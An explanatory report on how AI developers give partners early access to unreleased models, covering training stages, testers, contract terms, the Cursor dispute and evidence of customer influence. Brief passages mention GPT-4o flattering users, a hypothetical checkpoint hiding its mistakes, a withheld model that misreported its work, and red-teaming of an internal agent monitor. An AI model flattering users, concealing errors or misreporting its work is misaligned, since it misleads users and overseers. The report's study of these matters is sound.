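# Early Access to Unreleased AI Models: How Partner Organisations Influence What Labs Ship

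## What early access is and when it happens

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, says in *Behind the model launch* (2026) that a small group of customers gets each new Claude model days before everyone else, and that their assessments "directly shape" the version it ships. In the same piece, four businesses describe testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, but Anthropic does not name a change that any of them brought about.

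Early access is the use of an AI model by people outside its developer before general release, the point at which any customer or member of the public can use it. A business that tries an unreleased model in its own products during this period is an early customer. The practice is common among the few companies that build frontier models, meaning the most capable ones of their time. In March 2026, after a leak exposed a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that testing with early access customers was "standard practice across the industry". The groups are not always small. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before it released GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). (A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, risks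 and tests.)

Customers are not the only outsiders who get early access, and the kind of access varies. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, divide access into the part of the model that a developer shares, what the outsider may do with that part, and which group the outsider belongs to. A customer typically sends the model requests and reads its replies. A safety tester may also read the model's step-by-step reasoning or use a version without its safeguards. Outsiders with different access to the same model may therefore be able to find very different problems.

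### The stages of making a model

A developer starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, the collection combined public internet material, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a passage fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant.

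At this stage, outsiders supply data rather than test the model. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's list of data sources for the earlier Claude 4 models, which includes the public internet, third parties with non-public data, data-labelling services, paid contractors and users who opted in. The list covers all of training, so some of this data was probably used in later stages. In principle, the developer could still change anything about the model during pretraining. But pretraining is long and expensive, and a developer is unlikely to repeat it because a customer complains months later that the model knows too little about some field.

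The next training stages, called post-training, turn a model that predicts text into a product with a set way of behaving. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. OpenAI first uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains the base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by humans and existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the developer's system rates each one, and training makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

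The ratings come from reward signals, the scores used in training. People cannot read and score every response, so developers often use a reward model, a second model trained on human judgements to score responses automatically. OpenAI combines signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the company's Model Spec. The Model Spec is a behaviour document, a developer's published statement of how its model should act. Anthropic's equivalent is its constitution for Claude. Which signals developers choose and how they weight them shape how the finished model behaves, and OpenAI admits that choosing them well is difficult.

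Outside opinion can influence the model itself during post-training. Paid reviewers compare answers, users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the results can become reward signals. The developer can still change the model's tone, the length of its answers, and how readily it refuses requests or agrees with the user, and it can do so again after release. Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI issued five major updates to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, each with new post-training. A comment that arrives too late for one version may still affect the next, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether or when feedback took effect.

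Throughout training, the developer saves versions of the model called checkpoints, or snapshots. Anthropic tests several of them for dangerous abilities and bases its final judgement on the release candidate, the version it intends to ship, and on the trend that led up to it. OpenAI stated in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside testers of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. Testing an early checkpoint leaves the developer time to act on a finding, though the finding may no longer hold for the model that ships. Testing the final candidate avoids that problem, but the launch may be days away.

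Even the developer can have little time before release. Claude Opus 5's training data ends in May 2026, and Anthropic released the model on July 24. The remaining training and testing, both internal and external, probably had to fit into less than three months.

Once OpenAI has a candidate model, it runs automated tests, has its own specialists spend time with the model, and checks for safety problems. For the most capable models, the safety work includes red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack the model to find its failures. OpenAI then runs an A/B test, in which it gives a small number of users the new version and compares their clicks, preferences between paired answers and patterns of use with those for the old version. Under the process OpenAI described in May 2025, only some tests could block a launch. Those tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious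 users, while the company used its measurements of deception and invented facts more to track progress. It promised to let such behaviour problems block launches in future.

At this late stage, a developer can choose another candidate, postpone the release, or do a little more post-training. It can also leave the model unchanged and adjust the system prompt or the classifiers. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words, and it takes minutes to rewrite. Classifiers are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers, and the developer can make them stricter or looser without any retraining.

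Labs can also change a model after release. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Friday, April 25, 2025, and then found that the model flattered and agreed with users far too much. The company changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. But at that stage the public already has the product, and any outsider who gives feedback is an ordinary user.

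Safety testing has long come near the end of this sequence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most outside access to unreleased models happens no more than a few weeks before launch and at the developer's discretion. This may be changing. OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside groups run safety assessments while it was still training a model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). The company named no partner and set no terms of access.

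### Who gets in, and what developers ask of them

Early customers test the model on their own work. Anthropic wants to learn from them what the model does well, where it fails, and whether they could offer it to their own users on launch day. The last question is as much commercial as technical, because the customer is also preparing its own product. A software company will report that the model mangles a large codebase, but it has less reason to look for failures that would harm people who never use its software.

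Anthropic hires paid reviewers through data-work platforms to do piecework on the model's answers. They choose the better of several answers, judge whether an answer is harmful, and try to provoke bad ones, tasks Anthropic calls preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Reviewers mostly answer the question on the screen, so the developer has already decided what counts as relevant, whereas an early customer can raise whatever seems important.

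An assessor is an outside body that tests a model for dangerous abilities or unsafe behaviour. Examples include METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that deceive their developers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such work as open-ended, meaning that assessors use their own methods and reach their own conclusions about what the model can do. Sometimes OpenAI instead asks assessors to review its methods. Before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it retrained a copy to be as dangerous as possible and asked assessors to criticise the procedure. Their comments led OpenAI to change the procedure, so the documented influence was on a test rather than on the product.

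Most assessors have worked remotely, sending requests to a checkpoint through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for placing them inside the company, with access to staff, documents and internal systems much like an employee's. An assessor in that position examines the developer's conduct as well as its model. METR tried embedding an assessor at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found weaknesses that the company had not known about.

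Government institutes do similar testing. The two that come up repeatedly are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026). Their access can be extensive. In a September 2025 statement cited in eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic described giving government researchers systems at multiple stages of development, non-public configurations and details of its safeguards. But Anthropic provides this access voluntarily and can withhold it. The same article reports that the UK institute had no part in testing Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

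Domain experts contribute knowledge of their field rather than of AI. For GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a "helpful-only" model, one that answers any request, however harmful. The experts worked through biological scenarios they had devised and scored how much the answers would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI also consults a network of physicians on mental health and users' well-being.

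Two other groups are less closely tied to any particular model. On public comparison sites, visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Developers have entered unreleased models in these contests under code names. Voters usually give no reason for their choice. Members of the public also take part in consultations about how models in general ought to behave, such as OpenAI's "collective alignment" projects. They may never use an unreleased model, so this is not strictly early access, but it matters because it offers people a say over behaviour documents even if they are not customers or contractors.

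Users in an A/B test also have early access, in the sense that they use a version not yet on general release, but the developer picks them and learns more from their behaviour than from any feedback they choose to give.

### Three kinds of influence

When a company says that outsiders shape its model, it may mean any of several mechanisms, and Anthropic does not specify which in its article about its early customers. Full retraining seems the least likely, because only days remain before launch.

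One way outsiders can influence a model is by supplying training data. Their answers, ratings and corrections can affect the model through training without anybody at the company reading them or deciding to follow them. According to Anthropic's description of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, the training data may include user data from feedback or bug reports, but the description does not specify whether this includes early customers' reports. This influence is usually spread over very many people, so tracing a behaviour of the finished model back to any one of them is nearly impossible.

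Outsiders can also help to choose which version ships. At this stage the developer already has one or more candidates, and people's reactions tip the decision. Choosing between two versions cannot produce a quality that both lack, but it can decide a launch. Some of OpenAI's own expert testers felt that the GPT-4o update of April 2025 was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward signal in training the update. Because users' approval had already shaped the model, the A/B test was a poor check on the effects of that training.

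The remaining mechanism is a change to the safeguards or terms of release. The model itself may stay the same while outsiders affect which requests the classifiers block, who may use the model and when. Anthropic changed its defences after government researchers found ways around them, according to eWeek. The most visible change to the terms is a limited release, in which only named or vetted organisations may use the model. A developer may choose this on its own initiative. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI offered the model first to a limited set of organisations and reserved its strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

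In June 2026, OpenAI restricted the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the Trump administration asked it to, and said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default. Accounts differ on how involved the government was in selecting the partners. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* quotes OpenAI as saying that the partners' participation "has been shared" with the government, whereas NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US* reports that the government approved the partners' names, and puts their number at 20.

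## How partners are chosen and what they agree to

Developers publish little about how they choose who tries a model early. They invite some partners, and others apply. Many early customers are businesses that already build on the developer's models.

Invited guests may not know which model they are going to see. OpenAI invited five developers to a "preview event" at its headquarters a couple of weeks before it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. One of them, Willison (2025), recalls that he had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and a video release waiver. He could only suspect that the event was about GPT-5 or a downloadable model. The others were Claire Vo, Theo Browne, Ben Hylak and Shawn Wang, who writes as swyx. At least three of the five publish their opinions of new models, so the event could bring OpenAI publicity as well as advice.

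OpenAI has also taken applications from safety and security researchers for early access to its next models, through a call titled *Early access for safety testing* that closed on January 10, 2025. Applicants could propose new tests for dangerous abilities, or controlled demonstrations of how a reasoning model might seriously harm people if nobody restrained it. OpenAI encouraged demonstrations that would not work with models already in wide use. The company described the programme as a complement to its formal safety testing. In its present form, the call does not give the number of places or the criteria for choosing among applicants.

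Less is public about customers. The four businesses in Anthropic's article on Claude Opus 4.6 were Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, the app-building services bolt.new and Lovable, and the e-commerce company Shopify. Anthropic does not explain why it chose them, what they signed or whether either side paid the other. All four were well prepared. Harvey had its own benchmark of legal work, bolt.new had an automated testing platform, Lovable had a team responsible for evaluating models, and Shopify's engineers had already built planning software around Claude. If these companies are typical, a partner in practice needs a product that already depends on the developer's models and staff who can test a new one within days. That would favour established customers over newcomers, and over organisations such as schools or charities whose users are also affected by the released model.

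Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whom a developer turned down, or whether a partner that complained last time got another invitation.

### The terms for safety researchers

Researchers who applied through OpenAI's call had to accept the company's *Early Access Terms* (2024) as well as its general Business Terms. The early access document is short, is dated December 20, 2024, and lists o3-mini among the models offered.

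The opening clause of the terms says researchers may use the model only for safety research and may not share their access. They can probe it for dangerous behaviour but cannot build a product with it. The terms do not define safety research, and the boundary is unclear. Testing how well a model writes software, for example, might be safety research if the aim is to learn whether AI could speed up its own development, but product research if the aim is to decide which model to buy.

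The access clause gives OpenAI most of the control. Because the service is in beta, OpenAI may change, interrupt or cancel it, and may withdraw any feature without notice. OpenAI does not have to give a reason, and the researcher has no right of appeal under these terms. A researcher could lose access to the model partway through a study, or have to continue with a changed model.

The same clause lets OpenAI review prompts and the model's answers to enforce the terms. This is a problem for anyone with a private set of test questions, because a test becomes less informative once the developer has seen it. OpenAI has since described a stronger protection, which the 2024 terms do not include. It says it offers its formal assessors zero data retention where they need it, meaning it does not keep what they send.

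Researchers may not distil OpenAI's models, which means training another model to imitate their answers. They also may not try to extract the company's technology, use outputs to train a model, or infringe anyone's intellectual property or privacy. They may still score, count and analyse the outputs. The obvious aim is to stop a rival from copying an unreleased model under the guise of research, but the ban on training has no exception for safety work. Read literally, it would also stop a researcher from using the model's deceptive answers to train a small program that detects deception.

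Under the last clause, researchers do not have to give feedback, but OpenAI may use any they do give "without restriction". The company could turn a criticism into training data, add it to an internal test or quote it in an advertisement. The clause does not require OpenAI to credit or pay the researcher, reply, act on the feedback, or tell the researcher whether it did.

None of the additional terms deals with publishing results. That silence is not permission, since the Business Terms still apply.

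### What assessors sign

OpenAI's assessors work under more detailed contracts. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts it called illustrative, so individual assessors may have negotiated different terms.

One excerpt allows the assessor to use its own work for research, teaching and academic publication on three conditions: the use is not commercial, it does not disclose confidential information without OpenAI's prior written permission, and OpenAI has reviewed and approved the text in writing before anyone else sees it. The assessor either "retains" this right or receives it through a licence back from OpenAI. OpenAI would only need to license the work back if it owned it, so it presumably owns the work under some of the agreements.

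The definition of confidential information has the largest effect. It covers any model that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the proposed publication date, the model's outputs, and any work the assessor produced by using it. It expressly includes "versions and snapshots". Suppose an assessor finds in June that a checkpoint conceals its own mistakes, and OpenAI retrains the model and releases the corrected version to the public in August. The finding is still confidential because it came from a snapshot that the public never received, so the assessor can publish it only with OpenAI's approval. Findings that led to changes before release are the best evidence that outsiders influence models, and this definition makes them among the hardest to publish.

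OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts, but the published clause does not limit the grounds on which it may refuse approval and sets no deadline for an answer. A long delay could matter almost as much as a refusal, because an assessment is most useful to the public around the time of launch. OpenAI has approved some substantial reports, including METR's on GPT-5, Apollo Research's on the earlier o1 model, and one on GPT-5 by the security company Irregular. The approved reports don't show how often OpenAI refused or what it asked assessors to remove, and the unpublished drafts are confidential too.

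The terms of the agreement are confidential, so an assessor cannot publish its contract to show readers how much freedom it had, and two assessors cannot openly compare what they accepted. Readers of an assessor's report have to rely on the excerpts OpenAI selects to judge the conditions under which the assessor wrote it.

Another excerpt, which uses different names for the parties and may come from a different kind of agreement, is considerably more generous. The duty of confidence ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they are secret. Information that the researcher already had or developed independently is also exempt. A researcher may publish non-commercial findings from a generally available version of the technology without OpenAI's approval, whereas the stricter excerpt requires every publication to go through review.

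The assessor may also disclose information if a court or a law requires it, but must make reasonable efforts to limit what it reveals and to obtain confidential treatment or a protective order, and must allow OpenAI to participate in the proceeding. Neither excerpt covers an assessor that finds something alarming and chooses to warn a regulator voluntarily. The full contracts might. If they do not, the assessor would need OpenAI's consent to give the warning, or would have to argue that some law protected it.

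Compared with the 2024 terms for researchers, these contracts offer better access and money in return for much tighter control over publication. The trade is understandable because deeper access can expose dangerous material, and OpenAI has good reason to prevent the publication of instructions for a biological weapon. But the definition covers every finding about a checkpoint, including those to which that reason does not apply.

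### Who gets paid

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment, credits for using its models, or both. Some decline it because of their own policies on independence. OpenAI states that no payment depends on the results, but it does not disclose the amounts.

A rule of this kind removes the most direct conflict of interest, in which an assessor earns more for a favourable report. But an assessor that depends on such work for income still has a financial interest in OpenAI hiring it again. Credits raise less concern than cash because an assessor can spend them only on testing OpenAI's models, although a small research group might be unable to run its tests without them.

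The five developers who previewed GPT-5 spent a couple of hours experimenting with the models while a professional crew filmed them, and OpenAI used the footage in a launch video. Willison, who was one of them, describes this as paid time and refers readers to his disclosures. His wording suggests that OpenAI paid all five, though he can only speak with certainty for himself.

Two of the others, Hylak and swyx, reviewed the model in Latent Space's *GPT-5 Hands-On*, which appeared on launch day. They told readers about their early access and the video shoot but did not mention payment. Hylak had another interest, which he did disclose. His company, Raindrop, monitors other companies' AI products and had long wanted to add an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, but had found earlier models too unreliable. That morning it began offering customers an agent that ran on GPT-5.

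A fee for two hours of filming probably has little influence on someone in that position. The chance to have a new product ready on the first day is worth far more, and it would not appear in any statement about payment.

### What each side needs from the other

Raindrop shows why businesses want to stay on the list. A competitor without early access would have started testing on the morning Raindrop was already serving customers. The advantage grows if the developer adapts the model to its partners' products. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) states that the company trained the model on real coding tasks with early testers, and fine-tuned it to do well in coding products such as Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's own Codex. A business that loses its place could therefore find the next model better suited to a rival's product than to its own.

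Labs also need partners for their private tests. Questions from public benchmarks can end up in a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory more than ability. Private tests are much less exposed to this problem. OpenAI said at launch that GPT-5 had set records on many of its testers' private evaluations. Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, reported that GPT-5 failed half as often as other frontier models at tool calling, which means operating other programs. Manus, which makes AI agents, reported the best performance it had ever seen from a single model on its internal benchmarks.

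But privacy also prevents readers from checking those results. They have to trust a company that wants to keep its access and a developer that chose which results to publish. OpenAI's launch page quotes or paraphrases six businesses, and none of them complains about GPT-5. Readers can learn very little from this about how candid the businesses were, because OpenAI could leave out any that were less enthusiastic.

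### The Cursor dispute

Cursor was one of those six. It is an AI coding tool, made by the start-up Anysphere, that lets programmers choose among models from competing developers. Its co-founder Michael Truell called GPT-5 "the smartest coding model we've used" on OpenAI's launch page, but a year later OpenAI tried to end the relationship.

In June 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI that February, announced that it would buy Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, for $60 billion. The deal would make a partner with early knowledge of OpenAI's models part of a direct competitor to OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. SpaceX also disclosed that it had been training a model with Cursor for several months.

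SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14. On August 28, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to wind down the contract, with a proposed shutoff date of November 12. OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It argued that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. SpaceX now owns both Twitter and xAI.

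The announcement also disclosed some terms of a commercial contract. Cursor's custom agreement let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract provided for, about eleven weeks. Safety researchers under the 2024 terms get no notice period. But Cursor's notice covered only the models it already offered. OpenAI would not supply future models, including the forthcoming Astra, so Cursor's early access ended immediately.

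Truell replied that Cursor had been among OpenAI's very first users and had trusted its platform "to be neutral infrastructure for our business", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). He said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. That share suggests Cursor could have managed without them, but it does not account for losing access to future models.

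Programmers could have partly avoided the cutoff by connecting their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor and paying OpenAI directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) noted that this would work for chat and some agent tasks but not for autocomplete, background agents or automations. OpenAI also recommended that programmers install its own Codex extension inside Cursor, which would have moved them from a partner's AI product to OpenAI's.

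That recommendation points to a second possible motive. The market research firm IDC concluded in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the decision had turned access to models into "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex. OpenAI may also have been sincerely worried about breached contracts, since a competitor that trains its own coding model could clearly use another company's outputs. Either motive would have led to the same announcement.

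OpenAI did not cut off Cursor's access on November 12 but extended it without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. SpaceX then renamed the tool Grok Build. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reported that the companies announced a new agreement on December 2 that keeps OpenAI's models in Grok Build and adds Astra. The deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. OpenAI said technical progress by both teams made the deal possible.

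The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) noted that neither company disclosed the financial terms, and the new protections remain vague. According to Clubic, the news site TechCrunch speculated that OpenAI changed its mind because it wants more revenue before it sells shares to the public, and because SpaceX might like OpenAI as a customer for its data centres. The reported announcements also leave open whether Grok Build will test unreleased models again, as Cursor did with GPT-5.

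The dispute shows that a long partnership and a glowing endorsement do not guarantee a partner's access. It also suggests that a popular product gives a partner some bargaining power, which an individual safety researcher lacks. It is weaker evidence on whether labs punish criticism, because OpenAI objected to Cursor's new owner and its announcement did not mention Cursor's reports on any model.

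### Do partners soften their criticism?

A partner has reason to be careful about criticising a model in public, even if no lab has ever threatened it. The lab decides who gets the next model, doesn't publicly explain its choices, and may value a friendly quote on launch day. If a partner's own product runs on the new model, attacking the model also undermines that product.

Anthropic says early access works only if customers are as open about failures as about successes. It acknowledges that not all the feedback on Claude Opus 4.6 was glowing, and adds "that's the point". Paulo Arruda, an engineer at Shopify, says in the same article that when his team identifies problems, "Anthropic listens and iterates".

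Anthropic's argument is persuasive for private feedback, because a customer that hides a fault from the developer will probably have to ship that fault to its own users. Arruda's colleague Ben Lafferty remarks that this was one of the first early access periods in which he had no substantial feedback to give. That is a small piece of evidence for the argument, since he evidently had plenty to say in earlier rounds and Shopify was still on the list of partners.

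The same incentives do not apply in public. A customer that has already told the developer about a fault gains little by telling everyone else and risks losing some goodwill. Anthropic's article fits this pattern. In it, Anthropic assures readers that criticism exists but includes no specific complaints. Readers cannot tell whether the customers preferred to keep their complaints private or Anthropic left them out.

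The GPT-5 preview is the best counterexample. In Latent Space, Hylak wrote that the model was worse at writing than GPT-4.5, and probably worse than the older GPT-4o, and complained that it turned his professional posts into "LinkedIn-slop". He and swyx had both enjoyed early access, and swyx had taken part in the filming, yet the criticism appeared on launch day. Their review was very favourable overall, however. It called GPT-5 "unequivocally the best coding model in the world", and coding was OpenAI's main selling point to developers. So partners can criticise a model publicly, at least on a secondary point. It is unclear from the review whether they would have been equally blunt if the coding had disappointed them.

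None of these accounts documents a partner that toned down a criticism to keep its access. Such a case would be hard to document because the best test would compare what partners told the developer privately with what they later said in public, and non-disclosure agreements tend to keep the private comments secret.

OpenAI published part of that record once, when outside assessors reviewed its worst-case testing of gpt-oss. It listed which of their recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others. Readers could see that the assessors had found fault with OpenAI's methods and could judge its replies.

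## How early customers test an unreleased model

OpenAI listed what its gpt-oss assessors recommended, but no similar list appears to exist for customers. The most detailed public account of customers testing an unreleased model is Anthropic's article on Claude Opus 4.6, which follows Harvey, bolt.new, Lovable and Shopify through the days before the launch. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases New Model That’s Adept at Financial Research* (2026) dates the launch to February 5, 2026. Anthropic published its article four days later, when it was already selling the model, so the article is best read as marketing as well as a record.

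### Four companies and Claude Opus 4.6

The customers worked with what Anthropic calls "pre-production research models". The plural may mean they saw more than one version, though Anthropic does not explain it.

Harvey's research team ran the model on BigLaw Bench, the company's own set of legal tasks, while experienced lawyers tried it on legal work. It was the first Anthropic model to pass 90% on the benchmark, scoring 90.2% overall and getting a perfect score on 40% of the tasks. If the overall figure is a simple average, the model averaged about 84% on the other tasks. Harvey's *Product Announcements* lists deal management, risk assessment and corporate strategy among the model's best areas.

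The score is less impressive beside those of older models. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026), published on the same day as Anthropic's article, reports that base models' scores had risen from 60% in the GPT-4o generation to 90% in the generation of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Opus 4.6 was therefore at most slightly ahead of models already on sale. Harvey was by then extending the benchmark to other countries' laws and harder research tasks. When Harvey (2026) tested the next model, Opus 4.7, in April, the score rose by only 0.7 points, to 90.9%, although the share of perfect answers rose to 45%. A test on which every leading model scores about 90% can confirm that a new one is not worse, but it gives the developer little idea of what to fix.

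Anthropic also reports that one of Harvey's lawyers ran a single query and found the output "smart and analytical, like it's actually thinking". Anthropic treats the match between the lawyer's impression and the benchmark result as a strong signal. One query is weak evidence, particularly from someone who presumably knew the model was new.

Staff at bolt.new set up a dedicated Slack channel but held back their first impressions to avoid biasing one another. This was sensible, because an excited message on the first morning could lead everyone else to look for the same strengths. The company's automated platform tested how well the model built apps, fixed bugs, understood existing code and designed pages. By the end of the first day, staff had filled a shared document with working test apps and specific observations.

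One bolt.new developer tried Opus 4.6 on a faulty graph that its predecessor had failed to fix in five or more attempts. Opus 4.6 found the cause on its first try. The program was sending eight searches at once to HubSpot, a service that stores customer records, and other queries were bypassing the code that limited the rate of requests.

Lovable ran benchmarks too, and its engineers set aside time for what they call "vibe checks", in which they build apps with a new model to see where it is stronger and where it fails. Alexandre Pesant, an engineering lead, used a side project about subway maps and itineraries that earlier models had failed at. At its maximum effort setting, the new model got further than they had.

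Shopify's engineers ran the model in their existing planning software. Paulo Arruda asked it to move something from one page into another menu, without giving further details. The model did so and added much that he had not asked for, which pleased him, though another user might have preferred that it ask first. His colleague Ben Lafferty had it translate a large code library from the programming language TypeScript into Ruby. The model first built an adapter so that the library's existing tests could run on the new code, then translated almost everything in one go, checking its work against those tests. Of the hands-on trials in the article, Lafferty's is the easiest to verify, because the translated code can be judged by tests instead of the engineer's impressions.

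Several of these trials share a weakness. Engineers like to try a new model on problems the old one could not solve, where it can only do as well or better. They will miss any decline on tasks the old model did easily unless they also repeat those tasks, which is the main reason to keep an automated benchmark. A single success also proves less than it seems to, because models give different answers on different attempts. The old model might have fixed bolt.new's graph on its sixth attempt.

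Anthropic is vague about how customers' feedback reached its staff. It mentions Slack channels "lighting up at odd hours", but the only channel and document it describes in detail belonged to bolt.new. It does not say whether customers filled in a form, joined a call or shared their test results, or who at Anthropic read what they sent. Although the testing is fairly well documented, there is no account of how a customer's report led to a change in the model.

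### GPT-5 and collaboration during training

OpenAI says it trained GPT-5 on coding tasks "in collaboration with early testers" and tuned it for products such as Cursor. This implies that outsiders were involved much earlier than Anthropic's customers, who were reacting to a model whose training was almost over. A company that takes part in training can influence what the model learns.

How much the testers could influence the model depends on what OpenAI means by "collaboration", which it does not define. They might have supplied tasks from their own code, rated the model's attempts, or reported failures that OpenAI's staff turned into new tasks. They might also have only commented on a series of checkpoints.

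A product like Cursor supplies the model with the product's own instructions and with tools for searching and editing files. Fine-tuning for a named product may involve training the model with those tools, or with imitations of them, which would teach it their formats and make it less likely to call them wrongly. This is an inference about the method, but it would fit Windsurf's report of fewer tool-calling errors.

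In one documented case, OpenAI used feedback from real developers to build an internal test of how well models follow difficult instructions. On the hard version of the test, GPT-5 scored 64.0% and the older o3 scored 47.4%. OpenAI does not name the developers or say whether it also trained on similar instructions.

Some GPT-5 testers were not involved during training. Vercel, which hosts websites and makes v0, a tool that generates web pages from a description, had a few weeks to try the models in its products. In December 2025, OpenAI executives told reporters that "Alpha customers", including Harvey, Notion, Box, Shopify and Zoom, had used GPT-5.2 for several weeks, according to Fortune (2025).

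Harvey and Shopify test unreleased models for both OpenAI and Anthropic. They are valuable to each company because they can compare its next model with its rival's on the same work, as far as any confidentiality promises allow.

### What a developer can change in days, weeks and months

No developer appears to have published a timetable of what it can still change as a launch approaches, so much of what follows is inferred from how models are made, with a few confirmed examples.

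With only days left before launch, the easiest things to change are the system prompt and the default settings. One such setting is effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Anthropic set the default to high for Opus 4.6 and, on the launch page, advised users to lower it to medium if the model was overthinking a task. A customer's complaint about slow answers could plausibly lead to a different default or to advice like this, though Anthropic presents this advice as its own finding.

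A developer can probably also switch to another checkpoint in days if it has one ready. In April 2026, shortly before the release of GPT-5.5, users briefly saw several "glacier-alpha" checkpoints in Codex's model list, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). The evidence is a screenshot shared by a user. It suggests that OpenAI keeps several working versions of a model at once, but it does not establish that these checkpoints were competing candidates for one release.

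Labs can still change their models at the last minute. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, 2026. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI later said the company had made substantial changes in the final three to four days, and that he thought some reviewers had missed them. This is the best available support for the idea that a few days are enough for customers' reports to matter. It is unclear from this account whether OpenAI retrained the models, chose different checkpoints or changed the software around them.

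If early testing lasts weeks, a developer could collect the failures that customers report, write similar training tasks and run another round of post-training. It would also have time to check whether the new training had made the model worse at other tasks, which is hard to do in three days. No source confirms that any developer did this in response to customer feedback before a particular launch, although the longer test windows for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 would have allowed it.

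Over months, a developer can change a model's manner more thoroughly, replace the model, or abandon a release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra almost two months later. The company had found that the earlier model was not good enough at staying within its instructions and permissions, or at telling the user what work it had done. Business customers care about both, but OpenAI did not attribute the decision to any of them.

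### Has a named customer changed a model?

Good evidence that a customer influenced a model would include the customer's name, the fault it reported before launch, and the change the developer made in response. Test results from before and after the change would make the evidence much stronger. No public example from a 2026 launch appears to include all of the first three.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic employee Thariq Shihipar wrote in a post quoted by Willison that the model "is the result of your feedback". Willison thought it addressed users' biggest complaints about how Opus communicated. But Shihipar was addressing users in general, and the public had already been using Opus 5 for two months, so early customers may have added nothing to the feedback from ordinary users.

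According to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI made a late change to which high-risk requests the GPT-6.2 models refuse, after finding that the models had become easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards). The card attributes the change to a regression in tests, not to a customer's report.

Theo Browne, one of the developers who previewed GPT-5, sent OpenAI a feedback letter before the release and later published it as his review. Willison (2026) quotes part of the letter, in which Browne wrote that the model could manage many subagents (copies of itself working on parts of a task) but would then interrupt with questions about internal details that no user could understand. When he asked it to make a new level for the video game Outer Wilds, it stopped after two hours to ask him which of two obscurely named video files one of its own reviewers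 was writing to.

Keverenge reported that other early testers had related complaints about models that got stuck in unproductive loops, abandoned assignments too soon and wrote needlessly confusing summaries. If Browne's letter had led to a repair in the last few days, it would be the missing example. But Sottiaux did not connect the late changes to Browne or any other tester, and the released model still had problems of the same kind.

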